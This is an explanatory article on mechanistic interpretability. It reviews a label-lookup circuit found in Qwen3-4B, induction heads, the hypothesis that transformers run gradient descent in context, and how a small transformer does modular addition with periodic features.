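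If the sink's value were exactly zero, the sink would only scale the head's output. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) derives that the output would then be the head's average over all the other positions, multiplied by one minus the sink's share of attention. In Qwen, the sink's value isn't zero, and setting it to zero in the reader layers lowered the margin by 0.33 nats on prompts without repeats and hardly changed it on the others. (Nats are units of log-probability, and a margin of 2 nats means that the model prefers the right label by a factor of about seven.) Replacing the sink's value with the one from another prompt lowered the margin by 1.50 nats.

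Sinks that look alike can have different functions. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two kinds in image models. Some sinks have value vectors close to zero, and zeroing these or swapping in another sink's value makes little difference. Others send the same substantial vector to many positions. The sink in Qwen fails the test for the first kind, so "doing nothing" is only an approximate description of its role in the lookup.

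*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a trial in which developers added a learnable attention sink to a language model. It absorbed much of the unused attention in some heads, but in others the first token remained the main sink. A network given a designed part may therefore still rely on one that emerged during training.

### Evidence for the slots, readers and brakes

To locate the stored label, Gao and Gao swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, which lowered Qwen's margin by 7.18 nats. Patching the keys and values at the label tokens in every layer reproduced the whole change, as it would in any transformer, even one with random weights, because the two prompts differ only at those tokens. Patching only the values in layers 21 to 29 is more informative, and it reproduced 86 percent of the change. For the eight sharpest readers, the values lowered the margin by 2.16 nats while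 the keys raised it by 0.56, so the readers get the label through their values.

Replacing one example's sentence with a sentence of the other class, without changing its label, lowered the margin by 2.87 nats. Replacing it with another sentence of the same class and length changed the margin by only 0.08 nats, so the drop seems to come from the change of class. This time the same eight readers' keys accounted for 0.55 nats of the drop, and their values moved the margin slightly the other way. The keys in layers 21 to 29 reportedly account for 2.35 nats in total, but the detailed results give that number for keys and values together. The clean separation between keys and values is therefore shown only for eight heads, which account for about a fifth of the effect.

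Some properties of a sentence, such as whether a word has an even number of letters, never become usable classes, however many examples the prompt contains. When Gao and Gao wrote such a class into both the matching slots and the query themselves, accuracy rose from 50 to 71 percent. Writing it into only one of the two had almost no effect, as expected if the readers compare the slots with the query.

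Knocking out twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, about the whole margin, on prompts that were not used to select them. Knocking out the 24 brakes raised it by 1.39 nats. Knocking out random heads from the same layers changed it by 0.02 and 0.22 nats, respectively.

Evidence for the path into the gate is less consistent. The gate signal averages about +18 when labels repeat and −21 when they don't. In one experiment, removing the duplicate-token heads lowered the signal from 18.3 to −0.3, while removing sixteen random heads changed it by less than 1. In a later experiment on fresh prompts, what appears to be the same intervention lowered it only from 18 to 13, and Gao and Gao don't explain the difference. The path out of the gate is also only partly identified. Deleting the gate direction from the queries of twenty readers removed a quarter to a third of the gate's effect on the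 answer in one experiment and about half in another. A search through the other heads and the MLPs found no second route.

### Why there are so many readers

No head in Qwen adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer directly. Gao and Gao argue that a larger margin therefore requires many heads, even though a single reader can distinguish the classes. This conclusion follows from the sizes they measured, but it doesn't explain why training made the heads' outputs so small.

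It also wrongly suggests that a few stronger readers could replace the rest. Doubling the output of three readers raised the margin by 0.40 nats on rare-word labels such as "zorp" and "quil". Removing the other seventeen lowered it by 0.89 nats, and quadrupling the output of the three recovered only about half of the loss. Multiplying their output by eight made things worse. The other readers must carry information that these three lack.

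### Keeping only the circuit

To test faithfulness, Gao and Gao kept the named heads and the late MLPs and replaced the output of every other head at the last arrow. The result depended heavily on what they replaced it with. The table gives margins for labels like "foo" and "bar", where the intact model's margin is 0.55 nats.

| Replacement for the other heads' output | Heads kept | Margin with the circuit | Margin with a random set of similar size |
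|---|---|---|---|
| Average over ordinary text | 67 | −0.88 | −0.79 |
| Output on a prompt of the same kind | 79 | 0.27 | −0.10 |
| Output on a prompt of the same kind | 189 | 1.44 | −0.09 |

Replacing activations with their averages over ordinary text pushes the model so far from its usual state that the test can't distinguish the circuit from random heads. Replacements from prompts of the same kind work better, but those prompts have to be chosen carefully. An early version of the test used a prompt with the same sentences and a different pair of labels, which helped the circuit answer. The 79 heads scored 0.49 nats above the intact model in that version, but 0.28 nats below it with a properly matched prompt.

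The 189 heads are about a sixth of the model's heads, and Gao and Gao call the circuit complete in the layers where the lookup happens. The heads are sufficient for the behaviour, but they overshoot the full model's margin. Keeping no heads gives a margin of −0.14, so the faithfulness formula from the MIB benchmark gives about 2.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is partly because at least 73 of the last 110 heads were added because removing any one of them lowered the margin, a criterion that excludes heads that oppose the answer. The test also leaves every earlier position intact, so it doesn't test how the slots are built.

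### What replicates in three models

Gao and Gao repeated the main experiments in SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which come from different developers. They count a link as replicated if the effect has the same sign, even if its size differs, its interval excludes zero, and the control shows no effect. The table compares some of the results.

| Measurement | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
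| Share of the effect of changing one sentence's class that twenty readers carry (rare-word labels) | 60% | 105% | 45% |
| Share of that effect lost after holding the later heads and MLPs fixed | 64% | 63% | none |
| Share of the gate's effect lost after deleting it from the readers' queries | 26–47% | 12–46% | 37–79% |
| Prompts without repeats that still receive a label | 10% | – | 67% |

All three models store a class and a label in each slot and have readers that contribute much of the answer. In Qwen and SmolLM3, later components relay most of what the readers write, while in Llama the readers seem to affect the logits directly. Llama's gate is also much weaker. Some heads that look like induction heads keep Llama's readers attending to the sink, and removing those heads raises the margin by about 1 nat.

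The link from the duplicate-token heads to the answer replicates worst. Removing these heads moved the gate signal in the expected direction in every model, but it raised the margin by 0.90 nats in SmolLM3 and lowered it by 0.39 nats in Llama. Gao and Gao suggest that these heads also carry other information.

Testing heads one at a time could easily miss the brakes in Llama. No single head changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats, but removing the 24 highest-ranked brakes together raised it by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for random heads.

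Several of Gao and Gao's other predictions failed. They expected further training on prompts with many examples to strengthen the brakes, since recency bias lowers accuracy there, but it left the brakes unchanged and made the readers more important. They expected removing the seven heads that write most directly to the answer to reduce performance by 0.3 to 0.5 nats, but the reduction was 0.16, with an interval that includes zero. When they moved a search to labels with real meanings, they expected at most ten more late heads to matter and found 37. Reporting these failures makes the successful predictions more credible, because many of those were also recorded before the data came in.

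The three models therefore share the main roles but only part of the wiring. The evidence comes from short sentences, mostly with two classes and single-token labels, and the main experiments use at most twelve examples. The preprint is new, and nobody appears to have published a replication or a reply.

Older work supports parts of the account. *Label Words are Anchors* (2023) found that label words gather information from the examples in early layers, and that later layers extract it. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar process in which models encode each text and merge the result with its label token. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025), a related study of Gemma-2 2B, found that the importance of one step in its circuit varied between tasks, so the label-lookup circuit may not cover other ways of learning from examples.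 Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, traced three stages (abstraction, induction and retrieval) in three model families as they applied abstract rules. Patches from the induction stage worked even between prompts with no tokens in common. This resembles a lookup by class instead of by word, but the task is different and doesn't test the gate or the brakes.

### The hand-built network

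Gao and Gao next set the weights of a three-layer network with the same wiring by hand. The first layer copies each sentence's class to its label, copies the query's class to the last arrow and marks repeated labels. A head in the second layer averages the repeat marks to produce the gate. In the third layer, the readers match classes and copy labels, and the first position serves as a fixed sink.

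On prompts with repeated labels, the network has a margin of 0.83 nats, and the sink gets 2 percent of the readers' attention. Disabling the repeat detector raises the sink's share to 54 percent and lowers the margin to 0.39. Adding the gate direction by hand restores the margin to 0.84, and deleting that direction from the readers' queries brings it back to 0.39. Removing the writers reduces the margin to zero.

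This proves that the proposed parts are enough to produce a gated lookup, but many of the matching results were guaranteed by the network's design. The network follows the attention formula to sixteen decimal places because its readers use exactly that softmax. It also has no brakes, and it starts with the class of each sentence in a reserved part of the stream, so it doesn't have to recognise that omelets and steaks are both food.

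In the hand-built network, the gate acts only through the readers' queries, so deleting it from those queries cancels its entire effect. In Qwen, the same deletion cancelled at most about half of the effect. The design is therefore a sufficient mechanism for label lookup, but it does not accurately describe how the parts of the pretrained model are connected.

### The gate that depends on the training data

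To test whether training would produce the same parts, Gao and Gao trained networks with four layers, eight heads per layer and 3.4 million parameters on an artificial version of the task. The vocabulary contains 48 words, each belonging to two of eight hidden classes. A sentence consists of three words that share exactly one class, so no single word is enough to identify the sentence's class. Each prompt has two to six examples, with labels newly drawn from a set of 32.

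Six networks were first trained, three on data with only repeated labels and three on data that mixed prompts with and without repeats. All six learned the task and reached margins near 10 nats. Swapping the contents of a slot moved the answer by 7 to 11 nats, and one or two heads in the last layer acted as readers. The task therefore does not require the large number of readers found in Qwen.

None of the six networks had a gate. A direction fitted to separate the two kinds of prompt did little better than chance on new prompts, with accuracies between 45 and 62 percent, and adding it to the stream had no consistent effect. The networks also answered equally well whether or not a label had repeated.

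This is probably because lookup always gave the right answer in their training data. In much of the text used for pretraining, arrows and words don't form a consistent mapping. Gao and Gao reasoned that a pretrained model might use repetition as a cue that lookup is likely to work.

They tested this with a third kind of training data. Half the prompts had repeated labels and worked as before. In the other half, no label repeated and the correct answer was a random label that had not appeared in the prompt, so lookup always failed. Four of five networks learned the task, and all four developed a gate. The table gives their margins on new prompts. The last two columns show the margins after the experimenters pushed the stream along the gate direction, with the result of an equally large random push in brackets.

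| Network | No repeats | Repeats | Repeats, pushed towards "no repeats" | No repeats, pushed towards "repeats" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 9.1 | 0.7 (7.0) | 1.8 (1.5) |
| 2 | 2.3 | 9.0 | 1.1 (5.8) | 8.0 (1.8) |
| 3 | 2.0 | 8.7 | 8.1 (7.1) | 4.0 (0.9) |
| 4 | 2.0 | 8.7 | 7.3 (8.2) | 2.9 (1.9) |

The margins with and without repeats differ clearly in all four networks, but the pushes worked less reliably. One network responded strongly to pushes both ways, two to pushes only one way, and the fourth barely responded. The fitted direction is therefore only part of the signal in some of the networks, as it seems to be in Qwen.

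The new data required different behaviour on the two kinds of prompt, so it is not surprising that some gate appeared. Khemais built a switch into his marker networks in the same way. The comparison with the six earlier networks is a stronger result. Storage and reading developed in all ten networks that learned the task, while the gate developed only in the four whose training penalised lookup on unrepeated labels.

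A small network may thus lack a part because of its training data. Someone who had studied only the first six networks could reasonably have concluded that label lookup needs no gate. Network size was not the obstacle, since all three experiments used the same architecture. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) reports a similar dependence on data in small transformers trained on sequences from a limited set of random processes. Whether the networks memorised those processes or learned to handle new ones depended on how many there were, and different subcircuits carried out the two solutions.

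The experiment doesn't establish why pretrained models have a gate, because nobody removed unreliable mappings from Qwen's training text to see whether its gate disappeared. Gao and Gao also don't report whether the gate in the small networks works by drawing attention away from a sink, so the two gates may have the same function but different mechanisms.

Training checkpoints from OLMo-2, another family of pretrained models, show that these abilities developed in a different order than in the small networks. The first six small networks learned to look up classes but never learned to withhold a label when none repeated. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model could copy repeated labels at the earliest checkpoint tested and learned to withhold labels somewhere between 315 and 839 billion training tokens, but it never learned to look up classes. The 7-billion-parameter model was already withholding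 labels at 42 billion tokens and could look up classes by 630 billion. Withholding labels is apparently useful in ordinary text well before a model can do the full lookup.

### From the base model to the instruction-tuned one

Gao and Gao found readers, brakes and a working gate in the Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The largest single reader accounted for 22 percent of the margin in the smallest model and 15 percent in the largest. The combined effect of the brakes peaked at 4 billion parameters, although Gao and Gao had expected the brakes to grow steadily stronger with model size.

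The test on the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B used the same 189 heads, without a new search. With arbitrary labels, these heads alone performed at least as well as the intact model. Removing them reduced performance as much as removing every head at the last arrow.

A stricter test used labels with real meanings, such as "animal" and "food". Each prompt appeared once with the natural labels and once with the two labels exchanged, so that the examples contradicted the words' meanings. Half the sum of the two margins is the part that follows the examples, R, and half their difference is the part that follows the meanings, P:

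R = (natural + exchanged)/2 and P = (natural − exchanged)/2.

| Model | Natural labels | Exchanged labels | R | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B base | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| Qwen3-4B instruct | 14.05 | 0.55 | 7.30 | 6.75 |

Both parts grew by a factor of about 2.5. They still nearly cancel when the labels are exchanged, so tuning made the model much more confident on natural labels but barely changed how it resolves the conflict.

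The 189 heads alone kept 79 percent of R in the tuned model (interval about 58 to 98 percent), while a random set of the same size kept none. In the base model they kept about 94 percent, but the intervals overlap, so tuning may not have reduced the heads' share. This is good evidence that heads found in a base model can still perform the same function after tuning, at least in this pair of models.

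Gao and Gao conclude that tuning added braking around the circuit. Removing the unnamed heads of layers 16 to 27 raised P by 4.9 nats in the tuned model, compared with about 2 in the base model. But this effect also grew by a factor of about 2.5, so the braking increased only in proportion to the rest of the margin. A general sharpening of the model's answers doesn't seem to explain the growth either. With arbitrary labels, replacing every head at the last arrow caused a drop of 0.60 to 1.00 nats in the tuned model and 0.69 to 0.95 in the base model, so the growth may be specific to labels with meanings.

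The gate has the least evidence of any part after tuning. The base model's gate direction gave a positive signal on all 144 prompts in the tuned model, but every prompt contained repeated labels. A working gate should also give a lower signal when no label repeats, and pushing the stream along its direction should change the answer. Both tests would be easy to run with the matched prompts that Gao and Gao already used on the base models.

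## Induction heads and in-context gradient descent

The reader heads in Gao and Gao's circuit find earlier examples of the right class and copy their labels. Researchers had earlier proposed two mechanisms to explain in-context learning more generally, meaning any improvement in a model's predictions that comes from earlier text in the prompt. An induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. In-context gradient descent fits a small model to the examples in the prompt while the transformer runs, without changing the transformer's own weights. Researchers worked out both mechanisms in transformers of a few layers and then suggested that large language models use them too.

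### How an induction head works

Suppose token A is at position 5, token B is at position 6, and A appears again at position 20. Two heads in different layers work together to predict B:

1. At position 6, a previous-token head attends to position 5 and adds the identity of A to the residual stream. Position 6 now holds both B and the information that A came before it.
2. At position 20, the induction head forms its query from A. Its keys describe the token before each position, so position 6 matches.
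3. The induction head copies B from position 6 and raises its logit.

If t(i) is the vector for the token at position i, the induction head's attention score is roughly

score(i, j) = t(i)ᵀ W t(j − 1),

where W gives high values when the two tokens are the same. A one-layer transformer can't compute this, because its key at position j depends only on the token at j and its position.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, identify induction heads with two scores computed on random tokens, so that memorised phrases can't affect the results. For the prefix-matching score, they repeat a sequence of 25 random tokens four times and average the attention from each token to the tokens that followed its earlier copies. The copying score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much the head raises the logit of the token it attends to, compared with the other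 tokens in the sequence.

In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism, in which an earlier head attends from the second A to the first and copies the first A's position. The induction head then shifts this position forward by one and attends there. A head that works this way can also score high, so a high score in a pretrained model doesn't show that the head is wired like the ones in the small networks.

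### The case from small models to large ones

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers with 1 to 40 layers, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. This difference rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and induction heads formed in the same window. Only the one-layer models showed neither the rise nor induction heads. Trott found similar timing for previous-token heads in Pythia, which comes from another developer.

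Changes in individual predictions also fit copying. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Copying explains this new mistake better than a general improvement in language modelling does.

Timing alone can't show that the heads cause the improvement. The models may have been learning to combine layers in general, which would make many mechanisms possible at once. To test the link more directly, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the previous token:

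k′(j) = σ(α)k(j) + (1 − σ(α))k(j − 1),

where α is a learned number and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. This gives an induction head the information it needs without a previous-token head. With the change, one-layer models showed the jump in in-context learning, and two-layer models showed it earlier. Access to the preceding token is thus the missing ingredient in the smallest models, although larger models may use it for other things as well.

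The strongest evidence comes from removing heads, which was done only in models of up to six layers.

| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Full-scale, up to 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | yes | yes | yes, but with only 14 or 15 checkpoints per model |
| Removing induction heads reduces in-context learning | yes, by almost all of it | yes, but their share is uncertain | not tested |
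| The weights explain how the heads work | yes, for the heads examined | no | no |

In the main ablations, Olsson and colleagues set a head's output to zero but kept all attention patterns at their original values. The test therefore measures what a head contributes to the logits, directly or through later components, but not how it affects where later heads attend. A previous-token head can look unimportant even if the induction head needs it to find its target. The ablations support the role of the induction heads, but they don't test the whole two-head circuit.

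For the largest model, Olsson and colleagues relied on examples of single heads. One head with a prefix-matching score of 0.85 also attended to the matching word when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another was tested on lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It gave about 65 percent of its attention to earlier lines of the same type as the current line. If the four types were equally common, attention spread evenly over the earlier lines would give them about 25 percent.

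These heads match by meaning as well as by token, much as Gao and Gao's readers match by class. But they are hand-picked examples, and the translation head's copying score is only 0.20. They show that an induction head can do more than repeat text, but not how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on such heads. Models with more than 16 layers also had a few heads that attend like induction heads but lower the logit of the token they attend to, as GPT-2's negative name movers do.

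The measure of in-context learning may miss much of what larger models do better with a prompt, including learning a new task from a few examples. After the jump, the measure was about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model, because the larger model gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens.

### Induction heads and few-shot tasks

*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) cites later ablations by Crosbie and Shutova that test these few-shot tasks directly in larger models. Removing a small fraction of the strongest induction heads reduced the benefit of examples by up to about 32 percent on abstract pattern tasks and also weakened it on language tasks. Olsson and colleagues lacked this kind of causal evidence for large models. At least two thirds of the benefit remained after the ablations, though weaker induction heads or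 backups may account for some of it.

Literal copying can't solve every few-shot task. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", an induction head that matches the colon could copy "cold" or "short", but neither is the answer. Other heads, called function-vector heads, could write a representation of the task (here, "give the opposite") for later layers to apply to "big". The two kinds can overlap, since the same head might copy on random tokens and represent a task on other prompts. Separating them requires ablating each kind while leaving the other intact, and comparing how much performance drops on tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt.

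Sabry and Belz asked whether making induction heads more prominent makes them more useful. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text, and others for the same number of steps on text mixed with short artificial sequences. In one version, each sequence was 20 random tokens followed by the same 20. At first, a sequence preceded half of the texts on average, and this share fell to zero by the end of training.

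The artificial sequences made induction heads appear a few layers earlier in the two smaller model sizes, but did not consistently improve performance. On 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the 1-billion-parameter model trained only on text did best. It also predicted ordinary text better, with a perplexity of 14.1 against 14.9 (lower is better).

They then ablated the highest-scoring induction heads, or the same number of random heads, and measured the relative change in the average score on these tasks.

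| Parameters | Text only: induction heads | Text only: random heads | With repeated sequences: induction heads | With repeated sequences: random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Sabry and Belz conclude that models trained only on text depend more on their induction heads, while training with artificial sequences produces more redundant ones. Comparison with ablating random heads makes this less certain. In the 0.5-billion-parameter models, the gap between the effects of ablating induction heads and random heads is 10.4 points with text only and 14.1 points with repeated sequences, the opposite of what their conclusion would predict. Ablating random heads also improved the smallest text-only model by 17 percent, so the measurements may be too noisy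 for small differences to mean much.

The selection of heads causes another problem. The ablation removed the top 2 percent of heads in each layer. With 12 to 24 heads per layer, that meant one head from every layer, whether or not the layer contained an induction head. Of the 30 heads selected in the 1-billion-parameter models, only 12 had a positive induction score after training on text alone, and only 6 after training with repeated sequences. The text-only model may have lost more because the ablation removed more real induction heads from it. If so, a stronger signature went with greater dependence, at least at this size.

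Having induction heads is still different from needing them for a particular task. In Xu's comparison, removing induction heads hardly affected indirect object identification in any of the three models. A high prefix-matching score identifies a candidate, but only an ablation on the task itself can show whether the task depends on it.

Sabry and Belz also found that some mechanisms are hard to produce through training data. In another version of the experiment, the second half of each artificial sequence repeated the first in reverse order. No head in any of the models scored above about 0.04 for backward copying, whereas the strongest forward-copying heads in the two smaller model sizes scored close to 1. A small network trained only on reversed sequences might well develop a backward-copying head, but that would be little evidence of whether a language model has one.

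### Deriving a gradient step from attention

The case for gradient descent begins with linear regression. The prompt contains N examples, each with an input vector xᵢ and a target yᵢ, and ends with a query x_q whose target is missing. A linear model with weights W predicts Wx. Its squared-error loss on the examples is

L(W) = (1/2N) Σᵢ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖².

One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights by

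ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ.

If the weights start at zero, the term Wxᵢ disappears and the new weights are (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ. The prediction for the query is then

ŷ = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ · x_q).

Each example contributes its target, weighted by how similar its input is to the query. An attention head without the softmax can compute the sum of these contributions directly, with xᵢ as keys, x_q as the query and yᵢ as values. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) gives explicit matrices for such a head, assuming that each token already contains both xᵢ and yᵢ. Its construction also works when the initial weights are not zero.

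One step of gradient descent usually doesn't solve the regression. Suppose the true rule is 2a − b for an input (a, b), and the prompt contains the examples (1, 0) with target 2 and (1, 1) with target 1. The right answer for the query (0, 1) is −1. The first example has no similarity to the query, so one step predicts η/2, where η is the learning rate. This has the wrong sign for any positive η. A second step uses the remaining errors on the examples. With η = 1.2, it moves the prediction from 0.6 to −0.24, and further steps bring it closer to −1.

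The formula also shows that the two proposed mechanisms can coincide. Let each xᵢ identify a token by a single 1 in a long vector of zeros, and let yᵢ identify the token that followed it. Then xᵢ · x_q is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise, so the prediction is a count of how often each token has followed the current one, which is essentially what an induction head computes. Von Oswald and colleagues also suggest that induction heads could be a special case of in-context gradient descent. Finding a head in a language model that copies from similar examples therefore does not favor gradient descent over induction. Distinguishing them requires evidence from a second step, because only gradient descent then uses the errors on the examples.

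### How closely small networks matched the construction

von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers on nothing but regression problems, each with a newly drawn rule. In most experiments, the prompt had ten examples with ten-dimensional inputs. A single layer of linear attention reached the same loss as one step of gradient descent with the best learning rate, and its predictions were almost identical.

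After correcting for a difference in scale, they found that the trained matrices looked like the constructed ones, and a network with the average of the two sets of weights performed equally well. The trained layer also got worse in the same way as gradient descent when the inputs were larger than in training. This is a much closer match than anyone has shown between an induction head in a small transformer and one in a large language model.

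The match weakens as the networks become more realistic. Transformers with several layers did better than the same number of ordinary gradient steps. von Oswald and colleagues could reproduce their behaviour with a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step, multiplying them by

H(X) = I − γXXᵀ,

where X contains the example inputs and γ is a number chosen to fit the transformer. For five layers with separate weights, they had to fit ten numbers, a learning rate and a γ for each layer. The predictions then agreed almost perfectly within the training range, but averaging the trained and constructed weights no longer preserved performance. The evidence for five layers is therefore mainly behavioural, and the extra parameters make a good fit easier.

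Restoring the softmax causes another difficulty. For a small score s, eˢ is approximately 1 + s, so a softmax head adds an unwanted average of all the targets to the similarity-weighted sum. A second head can subtract this average. In a trained layer with two softmax heads, von Oswald and colleagues found weights that cancelled the average in roughly this way. Two heads did much better than one, but still had trouble matching the loss of gradient descent.

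A softmax head also compares inputs differently, because its weights grow exponentially with the score. One can treat this exponential weighting as a kernel, a function that measures similarity after an implicit transformation of the inputs. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers may learn to classify in context by kernel gradient descent. This theory is closer to the attention that language models use, but kernel-weighted copying resembles label lookup even more than the linear version does.

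Language models also receive inputs and targets as separate tokens. When von Oswald and colleagues separated them, a two-layer transformer first learned to combine each pair in its first layer, then matched one step of gradient descent in its second. The first layer works much like a previous-token head. But in their network each input collected the target that came after it, which a language model can't do because its heads can't attend to later positions. A language model would have to copy the input to the target's position instead. The same restriction applies to later steps of gradient descent, which can't update the first example in a prompt using the ones that follow it.

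Researchers disagree about the algorithm even in networks trained for regression. Akyürek and colleagues found gradient descent only in smaller networks, while larger ones behaved like exact least-squares solvers. A larger model that learns regression in context might therefore use neither plain gradient descent nor the variant with transformed inputs.

### The comparison with fine-tuning in LLaMA-7B

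*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) addresses the step from small networks to language models. It distinguishes the claim that some transformer weights can implement gradient descent from the claim that pretraining on ordinary text produces such weights. The regression experiments support only the first claim, because the network was trained on prompts made up of examples of the same task used to test it.

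Shen and colleagues' objections to the constructed weights are less convincing. In LLaMA-7B, the construction would make more than 99.99 percent of the entries in the query and key matrices zero, and the actual matrices are far less sparse. But the number of zeros depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights to match removes the zeros without changing what the layer computes. Shen and colleagues also ask how a model would set the factor η/N, which changes with the number of examples. Softmax attention at least divides by the total weight automatically. Finally, they found that GPT-J's weights kept changing during training while its in-context learning stayed roughly constant. This rules out a single fixed set of weights, but the changing weights could still have implemented the same algorithm throughout.

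The order of the examples provides a better test, because gradient descent on all examples at once gives the same result in any order. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight news-classification examples in ten different orders. Its output probabilities varied much more than those of models fine-tuned on the same examples, even with two fine-tuning methods that can depend on order. This rules out exact equivalence with ordinary gradient descent, but not an approximate version combined with a preference for recent examples. Gao and Gao's label lookup has such a preference and is still usefully described as a sum over matching labels.

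In their main experiments, Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B one to eight examples from four classification datasets. They compared its answers with those of copies fine-tuned on the same examples, either in full or only in the value matrix of a single layer. In-context learning was usually more accurate. The table gives the accuracy of full fine-tuning.

| Dataset | Fine-tuned on 8 examples | Fine-tuned on 512 examples |
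|---|---|---|
| AGNews (news topics) | 42% | 69% |
| CB (inference between sentences) | 39% | 72% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 49% | 75% |
| RTE (inference between sentences) | 36% | 65% |

According to Shen and colleagues, in-context learning with a few examples performed about as well as fine-tuning on 512. They also found that the ten most probable next tokens overlapped more between two orderings of the same prompt than between a prompted model and a fine-tuned one. However, models fine-tuned with different learning rates or for different lengths of time also often had little overlap with each other. Low overlap with one fine-tuned model is therefore weak evidence that the underlying algorithm isn't gradient descent.

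These experiments count against the claim that a prompt has the same effect as fine-tuning the language model. Von Oswald and colleagues propose instead that the activations represent a small model, which is fitted one step per layer. Fine-tuning LLaMA for 200 passes over the examples doesn't imitate this. Shen and colleagues tried to come closer by changing only one value matrix, but acknowledge that they could not search all the possible sub-models. They call the equivalence an open hypothesis, which is a fair reading of their evidence.

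### Why induction heads carried over more easily

The small networks' training data partly explains the difference. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in small transformers trained on ordinary text, so moving to a large model changed the size and architecture but not the kind of data. Text contains many repeated names and phrases, and copying them improves predictions at every model size. The gradient-descent networks were trained only on regression problems. Pretraining text may contain too few such problems, or allow too many easier ways to solve them, for the same algorithm to develop.

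Induction heads are also easier to look for than in-context gradient descent. Anyone can run the prefix-matching test on a new model without knowing how it represents words. In a replication published with the original paper, Tom Lieberum used the same definition to find likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, both built by other developers. To look for gradient descent, a researcher has to decide what counts as the input vector, the target, the loss and the initial weights in an ordinary prompt. If the search fails, any of these choices may be wrong.

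But the test for induction heads is also less strict. Researchers have confirmed attention and copying in many models, while the closest match for gradient descent extends to the weights. GPT-2's alternative mechanism would fail if induction heads had to have the same two-head wiring. Much of what label-lookup heads do would count as gradient descent if the test required only a similarity-weighted sum of earlier targets.

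A decisive test in a language model would look for the error on each example after the first step. In the regression with targets 2 and 1, one step at η = 1.2 leaves errors of 0.2 and −1.4 (target minus prediction). An experimenter could give a model such problems in the prompt, search for these errors at the positions of the examples, and replace one with its value from another prompt. If the model runs gradient descent, its answer to the query should change by the amount calculated for the next step. The replacement should have no effect on a model that merely copies from similar examples, because copying doesn't use these errors. The calculation would need adjusting for a model that reads from left to right, since the error at each example can then reflect only that example and earlier ones.

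## Addition with periodic features

Addition is easier to search for in a language model than gradient descent because the inputs and the answer are all numbers, so one can compare how the model represents them. Researchers have also worked out how one small network adds, almost formula by formula.

### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, with sums that wrap around at p = 113. They trained it on 30 percent of all pairs. The network first memorised these pairs and only much later, after about 10,000 passes through the data, began to add the others correctly. This delayed jump is known as grokking. From the finished weights, Nanda and colleagues reconstructed an algorithm with three steps:

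1. The token vectors represent each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number. This places the numbers on a circle. The network uses several values of k, each with its own circle.
2. The attention heads and the MLP add the two angles by means of the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the output matrices compute cos(w(a + b − c)) and add up the results for the different values of k.

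The score of answer c is therefore

score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

where αₖ is the weight of each circle. The table works this out for 3 + 5 modulo 7, with k = 1 and k = 2 and both weights set to 1.

| Answer c | 3 + 5 − c | Score from k = 1 | Score from k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 5 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
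| 4 | 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | 3 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | 2 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

For c = 1, the difference is 7, which is a whole number of turns on both circles, so both cosines are 1. No other answer gives this result. With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than its neighbours. Adding the second circle, which gives those neighbours low scores, widens the gap to 1.60.

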